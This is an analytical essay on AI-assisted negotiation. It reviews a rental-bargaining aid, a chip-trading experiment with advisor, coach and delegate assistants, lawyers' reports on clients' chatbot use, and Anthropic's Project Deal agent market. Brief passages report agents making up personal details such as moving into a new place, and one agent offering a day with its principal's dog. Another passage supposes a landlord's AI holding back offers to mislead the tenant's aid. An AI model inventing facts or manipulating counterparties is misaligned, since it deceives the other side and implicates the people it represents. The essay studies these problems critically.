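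The other reason is that the two lines of research measured different losses. Warsitzka and colleagues found that the two sides together missed more value. In the rental experiment, the tenant's score fell as the number of issues grew, but the combined score of tenant and landlord did not change significantly. If the total stayed about the same, the landlord got more. With only 32 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate fall in the total, but the result suggests that when a person negotiates with an AI, overload may mainly transfer value to the side that isn't overloaded. Two overloaded humans would be more likely to lower their combined score.

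Experiments with human negotiators also suggest why extra issues cause trouble. *How cognitive issue bracketing affects interdependent decision-making in negotiations* (2022) reports four experiments with 815 people, in which negotiators facing more issues sorted them into many small groups and so separated issues they could have traded against each other. For example, a tenant who settles the rent and deposit first, and cleaning later, may miss the chance to accept a higher rent in exchange for free cleaning.

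### How the aid estimates what the landlord will accept

The visual aid consisted of a grid and a bar. The grid had a row for each issue and a column for each option, and a square turned green if a deal on that option looked likely. The bar summarized the whole negotiation. Its coloured zone narrowed as the range of likely deals shrank, and its colour ranged from red to green according to how good those deals were for the tenant. A separate copy of GPT-4 read the conversation and recorded the offers, and it had access to the tenant's points but not the landlord's.

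Behind the grid is a set of probabilities for each issue, which the system updates after every offer. The method is Bayesian: it starts from an earlier belief, multiplies it by how well each possibility fits the new evidence, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In words, the formula is:

*new probability ∝ old probability × fit with the latest offer × boundary factor × consistency weight*

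The sign ∝ means "proportional to", as the values have not yet been rescaled. The fit is 0.8 × *C* for the option the landlord has just offered, 0.4 for the options on either side of it, and 0.1 for the rest. *C* measures how consistently the landlord has behaved. The boundary factor lowers the probability of options outside the range of the landlord's past offers.

Suppose the landlord has made no offers yet, so each of the seven options starts with a probability of 1/7. The landlord then offers option 4. If we set *C* to 1 and leave out any boundary penalty, the seven fits are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 2. Since the starting probabilities are equal, dividing each fit by 2 gives the new probabilities. If the landlord offers option 5 next, the system repeats the calculation, starting from the new probabilities.

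| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any offer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| After an offer of option 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After a further offer of option 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Options 4 and 5 on the utilities issue are now equally likely. They are worth 55 and 80 points to the tenant, so the tenant would do well to press for option 5.

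Parmar and Silpasuwanchai describe the consistency weight as a kind of trust meter that gives an erratic landlord less influence over the grid, but it can't do this in the formula as written. The weight is the same for all seven options, so it cancels out in the rescaling. With a weight of 0.7, for example, the fits of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.56, 0.28 and 0.07, but the probabilities are still 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. The problem isn't visible in the worked example in the paper's appendix because the weight there equals 1.

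The score *C* does make a difference, because it applies only to the option just offered. If *C* drops to 0.5, that option fits no better than its two neighbours, so all three get a probability of 0.25 and the grid no longer singles out the latest offer. A similar score affects how dark the green is, so the aid can still respond to erratic behaviour through these two scores.

The appendix also departs from the formula by giving the full 0.8 to an option the landlord had offered earlier, as well as to the latest one. This produces probabilities of 52% and 45% for the two leading options, where the formula would give about 68% and 30%. A tenant would see no difference, because in this example any option above about 17% gets the darkest green if it is within the landlord's range and worth enough to the tenant.

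That last condition could hide good trades. The grid leaves a square blank if the option is worth less to the tenant than a set minimum, which is 55 points in the appendix's utilities example. A rent of $2,200 is worth only 20 points, so if rent had a similar minimum, the grid would leave blank the concession that makes the trade for utilities and cleaning possible. The grid can't show such a trade because it handles each issue separately.

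It also treats what the landlord has offered as evidence of what it would accept. A landlord who has never offered cleaning may still agree to it for a higher rent, but the grid would make cleaning look unobtainable. The green area is therefore not the zone of possible agreement, although the paper calls it that. A shrewder AI acting for the landlord could exploit this by holding back its more generous offers, so that the grid would discourage the tenant from asking for them.

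### Did the aid work, or did people get better at bargaining?

Despite these flaws, tenants did better when they had the aid. Their scores no longer fell significantly as issues were added. The small falls in the table may still be real, since a study of this size can reliably detect only medium and large effects. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai also measured how far each deal fell short of the efficient frontier, by which they mean the deals with the highest combined payoff. Deals made with the aid were closer to it by 12.4 points with seven issues, 8.94 with five, 5.50 with three and 0.09 with one. So the aid seems to have helped at three issues too, even though tenants' own scores hadn't yet dropped there.

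Tenants with the aid also needed fewer rounds, started their replies sooner, and made smaller but more frequent concessions. They reported less mental effort and time pressure, especially with five and seven issues, and rated the aid's usability at 81 out of 100. The paper also reports that they were more confident, but in the main comparison its statistics for confidence are identical to those for time pressure, so one set is presumably a copying error.

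The biggest problem with these comparisons is that everyone negotiated without the aid first, so they had already bargained with the same landlord four times before they saw it. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai reasonably argue that people who had used the aid couldn't then bargain as if they had never seen it. But a second group that did both rounds without the aid would have shown how much people improve through practice alone.

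There are good reasons to expect some improvement. In Warsitzka's data, experienced negotiators achieved about 2.4 percentage points more of the possible joint profit than inexperienced ones, and the experienced group included people who were only on their second or third task in a row. The rental study also had only 16 issues for the 32 places in its eight negotiations, so participants must have seen some issues more than once. A tenant who remembered how the landlord had reacted to the pet policy would have had an advantage when it came up again.

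Practice probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In Warsitzka's analysis, experience didn't significantly reduce the harm from extra issues, yet the gain in the rental study was greatest with five and seven issues. The aid also came in the second half of a long session, when tiredness would have worked against it. Still, it would be a mistake to credit the aid with all of the gain.

It is also unclear whether the Bayesian part was responsible, because the grid and the bar always appeared together and nobody tested them against a plain list of the offers so far. People can also manage long agendas without software. *Structuring success* tested an agenda that groups the issues into packages, and reports better joint outcomes than from discussing everything at once. Someone who plans the packages can avoid the scattering described above by putting the rent and the utilities in the same one.

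The paper also contradicts itself about how long the conversations took. Its results section says that the aid made them substantially shorter as the number of issues grew, but its discussion says that the aid made them longer. The discussion suggests that people felt less rushed anyway because the display changed their expectations. That explanation isn't needed if the conversations were shorter.

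### "Prosthetic, not prescriptive"

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai draw four principles for designing such aids:

- Give people little help with simple negotiations and more once there are too many issues to handle, which in this study meant more than three.
- Show which options might be acceptable separately from how close the two sides are to a deal.
- Be "prosthetic, not prescriptive": reduce the work of keeping track, and leave the choice of what to offer to the person.
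- Remove waste, such as repeated proposals that the other side has already rejected, without shifting the gains from one side to the other.

The third matters most for human agency. An artificial leg helps someone walk but leaves them to choose where to go. Similarly, an aid might show that both parties keep proposing low-value options but leave the tenant to work out what to do about it, rather than suggesting an offer of $1,200. A suggested offer is quicker to use, but it gives the tenant less reason to think about the trade, and it doesn't help if the tenant ignores it, as people sometimes do even with good advice.

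Professional negotiators have asked for something similar. *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2024) studied humanitarian workers who negotiate access to people in conflict zones. It recommends building AI tools around what these negotiators already do, such as weighing different compromises and checking information with colleagues. Such tools leave more of the judgment to the negotiators than a tool that gives them a finished position.

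Helping a tenant decide can easily become telling them what to choose. If one square in a row is dark green and the rest are pale, most people will take the dark one as a suggestion. The tenant still has something to decide, because the grid's colours don't distinguish an acceptable option worth 80 points from one worth 100. But the designers chose the minimum values below which a square stays blank, so a tenant who relies on the colours is partly relying on that choice.

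The fourth principle has less support than the paper suggests. The paper claims that the aid didn't redistribute value, but it also reports that deals became more balanced. The tenants' gains from the aid grew with the number of issues, while the gains in the combined score did not grow significantly, so some of what tenants gained may have come from the landlord. The shrinking distance to the frontier suggests that the aid also created new value. A tenant has no reason to object to winning back points lost through overload, but a landlord might not regard the aid as neutral. The first principle has a gap too, because a stream of single-issue approval requests can also overload a person.

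The evidence that the aid preserved human control is indirect. Participants wrote their own offers and could reject the landlord's, so they kept the formal power to decide. But they also had that power without the aid, even when seven issues overwhelmed them. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai infer control from the stable payoffs and the high usability score. A good payoff shows control only if a deal counts as one's own when it serves one's preferences, and people can find a tool pleasant to use because it saves them from thinking.

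The way people searched for deals is just as ambiguous. Their proposals varied less with the aid, which could mean that they searched with more focus, as the paper concludes, or that they simply followed the green squares. Researchers could test this by colouring a few squares wrongly and counting how many tenants noticed, much as Yang did with the altered letter.

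## A bargaining experiment with advice, coaching and full delegation

Tenants in the rental experiment had an aid but made every offer themselves. Zhu and colleagues, from Harvard and Google DeepMind, tested what happens when people can let an AI make offers for them. Their 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an advisor, one with a coach and one with a delegate, in random order. All three assistants ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with nearly identical instructions, so the experiment compares ways of dividing the work between a person and the same AI.

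### Trading chips with hidden values

The game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Three players each start with ten red, ten blue, ten purple and ten green chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has their own private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1 a chip. Players take turns to offer a trade, such as nine blue chips for nine red ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one at random to make the trade. Players cannot chat, and the game ends after each has made three offers. The increase in the value of a player's chips counts towards their pay.

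Qian and colleagues describe a simpler game in which one player valued blue chips at 30 cents and red chips at 10 cents. The player traded nine red chips for nine blue and gained $1.80. On the next turn someone offered ten blue for ten red, a trade worth $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left. So even a profitable trade can be a mistake if it uses up chips needed for a better one.

Human players liked to swap equal numbers of chips, which looks fair but often isn't. Suppose green chips are worth 50 cents to both Ana and Ben, while blue chips are worth 60 cents to Ana and 90 cents to Ben. If Ana gives Ben six blue chips for six green ones, she loses 60 cents and he gains $2.40. If she asks for nine green chips instead, each of them gains 90 cents. A player who only considers one-for-one swaps will miss this trade, and Ana can't easily find it because she doesn't know what the chips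 are worth to Ben.

A group's score is its total gain divided by the largest total gain available to someone who knew all the players' valuations and left no player worse off. Groups of people without AI scored 0.537. Groups of Zhu and colleagues' AI agents scored 0.595 in simulation, which the paper calls superhuman. Part of the agents' advantage came from a prompt that warned them against the human habit of trading one chip for one chip. Qian and colleagues also wrote an algorithm specifically for the game, which inferred what the other players might value from the offers they accepted and refused. Groups of these algorithms scored 0.73, the best known result and far above the language model's score.

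The 0.595 also measures how well the agents trade with each other, and an agent that does well among other agents might do worse for its principal when trading with humans. In the earlier study, GPT-4o matched the human score largely because its copies made generous offers and accepted each other's. A person who delegated to such an agent could end up giving gains away to the other two players.

### What people preferred and what they earned

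On each turn, players could act alone or use the assistant that game provided. They could overrule the advisor or the coach, but they could only read the delegate's reasons, not stop its move. Because players handed over only one turn at a time, even the delegate had much less authority than an agent that can sign a lease.

| Assistant | Would choose it for another game | Own offers made with AI help | Change in group score from the no-AI baseline | *p* | *p* after correction |
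|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 55% | +0.006 | 0.888 | 1.00 |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +0.026 | 0.506 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. One person who chose the advisor explained, "I also like that I still have full control." Someone who chose the delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

Only the delegate seems to have raised the group score, and the evidence for that is weak. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if access to the assistant had no effect. Testing three assistants gives three chances of a fluke, so the researchers corrected for this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by three. This raised it from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

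The paper's abstract is worded more confidently. It presents two findings, that people gained more with the delegate and that people in the same games who didn't use it also benefited. Neither the individual gain of 0.028 (*p* = 0.067) nor the gain of 0.039 for non-users (*p* = 0.054) was significant, even before correction.

The baseline also has problems. Its participants had played in the earlier study, so people weren't randomly assigned to play with or without AI. Zhu and colleagues write that pay and game mechanics were identical, with a base payment of $10, but Qian and colleagues report a base payment of $4 and a session about half as long, and they don't mention a time limit on turns. Zhu and colleagues also count 216 people in the baseline, but only 72 of them played with four colours, and the 0.537 matches the score of those 72.

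The comparison among the three assistants is more reliable, because every group used all of them in random order. Scores were 0.078 higher in delegate games than in advisor games, and 0.058 higher than in coach games. Still, people who watched the delegate make bold trades in their first game may have copied it later, and the experiment was too small to check for this.

### A preference for control, or a lack of information?

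Zhu and colleagues report that people liked the advisor best but performed best with the delegate. They suggest that people accept extra mental work and lower earnings to stay in control.

The average bonus was only $4.50, and on that basis the delegate earned each player roughly 60 cents more per game than the advisor did. Players could hardly have noticed the difference, because they tried each assistant for one game and the chip values changed every time. The instructions also deliberately left out how well the AI played. So people said they liked control without ever having to choose between it and a known sum of money.

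The paper favours "algorithm aversion" among several explanations, meaning a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs better. In earlier research by Dietvorst and colleagues, people became more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its output even slightly. That fits the popularity of the advisor, but so does simple uncertainty, since it is sensible to check the work of an assistant whose ability you don't know. People who trusted AI more before the game also used it somewhat more. Those who wanted no AI were slightly less confident in their own play than everyone else, so they don't seem to have refused it because they thought they were better.

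Showing half the players the delegate's record before they chose would help to separate the two explanations. If most of them still picked the advisor after learning that it would cost them 60 cents, their choice would be hard to call an error. People pay for control in other parts of life, and players who prefer to make their own trades would be getting that control for their money.

### Does a "human filter" explain the delegate's lead?

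All three assistants ran on the same model, so Zhu and colleagues argue that the delegate did better because nobody interfered with it. In the other games, people acted as a "human filter" by ignoring the AI on many turns, editing its offers or disregarding its comments, so fewer of its good ideas reached the other players.

When people asked the advisor for an offer, they sent it unchanged 70.6% of the time and edited it otherwise. After hearing from the coach, only 30.5% of users changed their offer, and people kept their first answer to someone else's offer 96% of the time. Some had presumably drafted a move the coach liked, so the coaching figures overstate how often people rejected its advice.

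People filtered the advisor's suggestions, but too little to explain its poor result. They consulted the advisor on about 55% of their offers and sent 71% of its suggestions unchanged, so about 39% of all offers in advisor games came unchanged from the AI, compared with 49% in delegate games. Replacing all three humans with agents raised the baseline score by only 0.058, so replacing a tenth of the offers seems unlikely to produce a gap of 0.078. People's edits were also mild. About half made the trade smaller and 37% made it larger, and the average change was a reduction of 0.58 chips in trades of 12 or 13.

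The trades that went through point to a different source.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted trades | 324 | 372 | 352 |
| Share of offers accepted | 44% | 51% | 48% |
| Average gain per trade, both traders together | $2.94 | $2.82 | $3.20 |
| Average gain when a person wrote the offer without AI | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

From these figures, accepted offers made with AI help work out to about $3.20 in advisor games and $3.30 in delegate games. The offers people wrote by themselves differed much more, at $2.68 and $3.11. Most of the delegate's advantage per trade therefore came from offers people wrote without the AI, and a filter on AI suggestions can't explain that part.

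Groups also completed fewer trades with the advisor than with the delegate, which contributed about as much to the gap between the two as the difference in value per trade. People who used the advisor accepted 40% of the offers they received, compared with 50% for people in the same games who didn't use it. The advisor may have made its users choosier, or choosy people may have been more likely to ask for advice.

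The results for the coach also don't fit the explanation well. Groups with the coach did slightly better than groups with the advisor, but they should have done worst, because coach users filtered out the most AI input. The paper's appendix also reports no significant link between how often people used AI for their offers and how much they gained. If unfiltered AI offers were what helped, people who delegated more often should have earned more.

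A weaker version of the explanation remains plausible. The coach's ideas often weren't raised in the negotiation, and an AI can't improve a deal if its principal ignores it. But delegate games that included people scored about 0.62, slightly above the 0.595 for agents alone. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it isn't evidence that human involvement lowered the score.

### Non-users who did well, and a 60-second clock

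People wrote better offers in games where a delegate was available. Zhu and colleagues first suggest that this was because the delegate acted as a "market maker", proposing larger and more lopsided trades to the group, which improved everyone's opportunities. Players who never used the delegate for an offer gained an average of 0.218 of the possible total, compared with 0.201 for players who did and 0.179 in the baseline. Zhu and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the fear that AI agents will exploit people who don't have one.

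The paper also gives a good reason to doubt this. People chose whether to delegate, and strong bargainers may have preferred to bargain for themselves when the only alternative was to give up the turn completely. Advisor games also had many valuable AI-assisted trades (158), but the non-users in those games gained only 0.162. If good AI offers helped everyone, these players should have benefited too.

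The same selection can happen from one turn to the next. A player who has spotted a good trade will probably make it, and hand the turn to the AI only when stuck. With an advisor, the same player might ask for a suggestion anyway, since they don't have to follow it. The offers that people wrote alone would then look better in delegate games even if nobody had learned anything from the AI. Requiring some randomly chosen players to delegate, as Zhu and colleagues propose, would show how much of the effect is not due to selection.

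The time limit may also have distorted the results. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. The researchers rejected a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it took more than 40 seconds. They estimate that a player who drafted an offer, waited for the coach, read its comments and redrafted would use 35 to 40 seconds. Players who delegated also had to wait, but had nothing left to do afterwards. Some of the people who ignored the coach may have been short of time, and stopping the clock while the AI worked would have avoided this problem.

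Players also couldn't tell which offers came from an AI. Zhu and colleagues suspect that people accepted the delegate's unusual trades partly because they thought a cooperative human had proposed them. Labeling AI offers might make players more suspicious, and the gains could disappear.

### Lost value, or goals the payoffs left out?

The paper gives two interpretations of the overrides. In the first, they waste money because people stick to small, even swaps, and a player who refuses to delegate also deprives the others of better offers. In the second, modest and symmetrical offers show that a person is trustworthy and willing to return a favour, and filtering the AI's proposals makes its optimizing acceptable to people. This behaviour might benefit people in a longer relationship, but it can't in a nine-turn game among strangers.

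The earlier study offers some support for the second reading. When Qian and colleagues asked players about their strategy, 112 responses mentioned profit and 56 mentioned cooperation. "I aimed to be fair and reasonable with my trades," one player wrote. The players were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, so at least some seem to have cared about fairness for its own sake.

However, equal swaps also have more ordinary explanations. They are easy to work out, and players reported no more effort with four colours than with two, as we would expect if they relied on a simple rule. Players may also have guessed that others would refuse anything that looked lopsided. Equal swaps didn't guarantee a fair result either, as the trade between Ana and Ben shows. Zhu and colleagues didn't ask people why they changed a particular offer, so an edit that made a trade smaller could have come from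 kindness, caution or a misunderstanding of the game.

Whether the override was a mistake depends on the player's reason for it. If a player only wanted money, an edit that lost money was an error by the player's own standards. If the player wanted a fair trade, the edit was the only way to make the offer reflect that, because the prompt gave the AI the "sole directive" of maximizing the player's surplus and players couldn't change that instruction. The experiment fixed everyone's goals in advance to measure success exactly, so it couldn't test whether an agent can learn what its principal wants.

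An override may sometimes benefit people outside the deal. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) sets up a market in which sellers can use an algorithm that keeps prices high. Its hypothesis is that prices may be lower if sellers can override the algorithm than if they let it set prices on its own. If so, the sellers' customers would benefit from the override.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses a distinction that the economists Aghion and Tirole drew between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI that proposes the options can gain real authority even if a manager signs off on each one. In the experiment, the players who sent the advisor's offer unchanged kept their formal authority. Some of them will have studied the offer and agreed with it, while others just pressed the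 button, and the 70.6% includes both groups.

### A chance to stop the delegate

Zhu and colleagues want to keep the delegate's gains while giving people back some control. Their main proposal is a veto window, in which the software would show the player the planned trade and the reason for it, then wait before going ahead unless the player cancelled. They suggest a default wait of 15 seconds, with a range of 5 to 30.

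A veto window differs from an advisor only in that the AI's offer goes out if the person does nothing, whereas with an advisor no offer goes out. A player who checks every trade is in effect using an advisor with a time limit, and one who stops checking has in effect delegated fully. Zhu and colleagues warn about the first case, because constant checking would cancel out the benefit. If they are right about the human filter, the veto would also bring back some of that filtering.

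They write that the window may restore "perceived control", which isn't quite the same as control. Fifteen seconds is enough time to reject a bad swap of chips, but not to read a lease. A useful window would have to be long enough for the decision, and the other side would have to be willing to wait.

The paper's appendix combines the window with limits that the player sets beforehand: a minimum gain per trade, a maximum number of chips to give away and colours that the agent must never offer. A separate program would check each offer and block any that broke these rules, so the model couldn't get around them. The tenant who lets an agent sign for up to $1,400 sets a similar limit. Players could also express goals that the experiment left out by writing general instructions, such as to build a relationship with a particular player.

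The sample code for the limits enforces the minimum gain by reading the gain from the AI's own output, but the format for offers in the same appendix has no field for that number, so the check would never block anything. This is easy to fix in the chip game, because the program has each chip's value to the player and can calculate the gain itself. In a negotiation over renting a flat, the program would have to rely on someone's estimate of what the flat is worth to the tenant, and if that estimate came from the agent, the limit would offer little protection.

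Another proposal is to show people the AI's track record after they have had time to form their own impression. This would address the uncertainty that may have discouraged people from using the delegate. It works best where success is easy to score. A tenant who saw a record of low rents, for example, still wouldn't know whether earlier clients liked their homes.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest switching between assistants, with coaching on early turns and delegation later. People would learn the game before handing it over and could better judge what the delegate did. But coaching was the least popular option and the one most hampered by time pressure, so many players might skip it. The system would also have to make the switch obvious, because people could think they were still drafting offers after the AI had started sending them.

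The paper also recommends judging assistants by how well the whole group does, because the assistant that individuals prefer may not create the most value. That standard makes sense for a market operator. But a benefit to the group is a weaker reason for any one person to delegate, especially since players who kept control of their own offers gained more on average than those who delegated them.

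The researchers tested none of these designs. Models have also improved a great deal since Gemini 2.5 Flash, so ignoring an AI's suggestion in a game like this could hurt a player's results more today than it did in the experiment.

### When clients bring AI advice to a settlement

The advisor in the chip game knew exactly what each chip was worth to its player, but a chatbot advising someone on a legal dispute has to estimate what the claim is worth, often from one side's incomplete account. According to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys find that clients' use of AI makes cases harder to settle. They report that it gives clients unrealistic expectations, introduces wrong or irrelevant case law, and leads clients to second-guess their lawyers more often.

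Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, describes similar trouble at two firms. At Meyer Wilson Werning in Ohio, some clients have told their lawyers what outcome to expect based on AI advice, even when it contradicted the legal advice they were getting. Samanth Kompa, an employment lawyer in Ontario, has had to talk frankly with clients who, after using AI, wanted to bring legally invalid claims against managers or co-workers. Both firms now cover AI use in their engagement letters, which set the terms between lawyer and client.

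Bad advice of this kind can stop a deal by changing the client's reservation value. Suppose an employer would pay up to $50,000 to settle a claim, and the worker would have accepted $40,000. If a chatbot convinces the worker that a court would award $80,000, the worker may refuse anything below $70,000, which leaves no zone of possible agreement. The worker made the decision personally and may feel fully in control, but based it on a false belief about what a court would award.

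These are lawyers' accounts of their own clients, and lawyers have a professional interest in clients who follow their advice. They are likely to remember the cases in which the chatbot was wrong. A client who uses a chatbot to catch a lawyer settling for too little is making good use of it, but none of these accounts shows how often that happens. The firm in Ohio now asks new clients whether and how they use AI, which at least lets the lawyer find out where a client's expectations came from before the other side makes an offer.

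## Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents closed deals without asking

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had AI agents run a second-hand market for a week. The agents traded real goods and closed deals without asking the people they acted for, whereas the delegate in the chip game made one move at a time while its principal watched. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes what the agents bought and sold. It also reports a hidden test in which some people had a weaker agent than others and hardly seemed to notice.

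### From a short interview to a swap of belongings

Sixty-nine employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office volunteered, and each had $100 to spend. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned from sales, minus what they had spent on purchases, so a bad price cost them money.

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before a conversation begins. One employee, Rowan, wanted an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck".

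The agents met on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns at random, and an agent could use its turn to advertise something, make an offer or close a deal in ordinary language. Rowan's agent said it wanted a bicycle and could spend up to $100. Another agent offered an old folding bike that needed repairs for about $75. Rowan's agent countered with $55, then accepted when the seller's agent suggested $65. Neither agent could ask the person it represented for advice, and neither person could step in.

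Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and instructions, and told participants only at the end which copy's deals counted. In that copy, the agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. People then met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

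Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think agents should operate this way in the real world. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and most were risking small sums that the company had given them. They had also agreed beforehand that the agents would close deals, unlike the tenant who had only asked an agent to look for a flat. They were more like the tenant who sets limits on Monday and finds a signed lease on Wednesday, except that most of their limits came from one short chat.

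### A stronger agent for some, a weaker one for others

In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only deals from an all-Opus market counted, so nobody lost real money because of the test.

Chance decided who got which model, which makes the comparison fairly trustworthy.

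| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so the price differences amount to about a fifth of a typical sale, though some were much bigger. Haiku sold the folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several bidders pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for it and came down to $35.

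The two price effects nearly cancel out when both sides have the same model. Anthropic's estimates imply that replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides of a deal would change the price by only 23 cents. So the stronger model's bargaining skill mostly moved money from one colleague to another, and Opus users got a better price only against someone with a weaker agent. The two extra deals are more likely to have created new value, although some may have been taken from other people's agents, since each item could go to only one buyer.

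One of Anthropic's figures makes the gap look larger than it is. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. But those averages cover different goods, and comparing the same items puts the buyer's disadvantage at $2.45. The $2.45 figure covers only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that it may overstate the effect if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

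### Why looking over the deals afterwards wouldn't help

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 in the middle. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Participants also ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 preferred the bundle from Haiku, the weaker agent.

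Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. That is probably right for most of them, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The ranking leaned towards Opus, and if 61% of people in general would prefer the stronger agent's bundle, a study would need about 170 people to detect that preference reliably. The fairness scale could also have hidden a disadvantage. Anthropic says it ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, the ratings from buyers who paid too much and sellers who got too little would have cancelled out in the average.

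Some of the 11 may also have judged correctly. A bundle can be the best of the four because it contains a book the person badly wanted, even if a better agent would have paid $2 less for it.

It is easy to see how the others could have missed the loss. Someone who sells a broken bike for $38 sees a friendly conversation and a price that sounds about right. The seller can't tell that the same buyer would have paid $65 without knowing what a better agent would have got, and Anthropic only knows that because it ran the market again with a different model. Unlike ordinary customers, who would see only one market's results, the survey participants could see the results of all four.

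This is a serious problem for any design in which the agent acts first and the principal checks later. The principal can catch mistakes that leave a trace, such as a purchase of the wrong size, but a weak bargain looks like an ordinary one and gives the principal no reason to dismiss the agent.

Experience won't necessarily teach them, because the average participant took part in about five deals in the market that counted, whereas Anthropic used 782 deals from all four markets to estimate the price effects. A consumer organisation could give competing agents the same goods to sell and publish the prices each one gets.

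In this market, it is partly true that if people were just as satisfied, they can't have lost much. At roughly $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would have cost somebody about $13 over five deals, plus whatever the missed deals were worth. Some participants also weren't trying to get the best price. Mark told Claude that he was dealing with coworkers and that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". If his agent sold something for $3 less, that may have been what he wanted.

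But Mark's satisfaction counts for more than the bike seller's would, because Mark had decided what he was willing to give up. A seller who is happy with $38 and has never heard of the $65 hasn't decided to give up the other $27. Nearly anyone who saw both offers from the same buyer would take the higher one, so the $27 is a loss by the seller's own preferences, even if the seller never notices it.

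The sums were also small because the goods were cheap. The buyer's disadvantage was about 12% of the average price of $20.05, and 12% of a $1,400 rent is about $170 a month. Nobody knows whether the percentage would be the same for rents. Tenants can look up what similar flats cost, which should help a weak agent, but a landlord has far more reason to pay for a strong agent than a colleague selling a spare bike does.

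### The second snowboard

One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it a little uncanny that Claude had inferred his taste so accurately from so little information. But the purchase was a failure, because liking a snowboard is a good reason to buy it only if you don't already have it, and the agent apparently had no information about what he owned. In terms of the tracking condition, the agent responded to his taste but not to the fact that he already had the snowboard, which should have decided the matter.

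The snowboard buyer's agent didn't disobey; it lacked a piece of information that nobody had thought to give it. Another employee, Mikaela, told her agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself, and it bought the 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Her instruction was strange, but it included a purpose and a price limit, and the agent kept to both.

Agents also filled gaps by making things up. One offered a colleague a free day with its principal's dog, which led to a long discussion between the two agents. One agent explained its late reply by saying it had been busy "moving into my new place", and mentioned a new chair. Anthropic calls such details confabulated and suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human chatting online. The outing with the dog did take place.

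Invented small talk does no harm between colleagues, but if a landlord's agent asks why a tenant is moving, a tenant's agent with the same habit might invent a new job. The landlord might rely on that answer, and the tenant would be implicated in their agent's lie, which they might never read.

A longer interview would probably have caught the snowboard problem, but it couldn't cover everything another party might ask about a person. An agent also needs a rule for what to do when it doesn't know the answer, such as saying so or checking with its principal, though Project Deal didn't allow agents to check.

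Asking for approval before each deal would also have prevented the snowboard purchase, since the buyer knew what he already owned. It would have done little for the bike's seller, who would have been no better informed when asked to approve $38 than when told about the sale afterwards. People can correct an agent's mistakes about themselves fairly easily, but it is much harder for them to correct its mistakes about what the other side would have paid, which are the mistakes a stronger opponent exploits.

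### Does it matter what people tell their agents?

Telling an agent to be tough didn't seem to achieve anything in Project Deal, so people with a weaker model may not be able to make up for its worse prices with better instructions. One participant, Brian, asked his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude later read all the interviews and picked out the people who had given aggressive instructions. Their goods were 5 percentage points more likely to sell (*p* = 0.43), and as buyers they paid 56 cents more (*p* = 0.78). Neither result is distinguishable from chance. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

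That finding applies only to instructions to be tough. An asking price is an instruction too, and items with higher asking prices sold for more, although better goods could explain both prices. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggressive bargaining may have differed in other ways. Anthropic doubts that the agents were simply bad at following instructions. It points to the cowboy agent, which stayed in character throughout, but putting on a voice is easier than bargaining harder.

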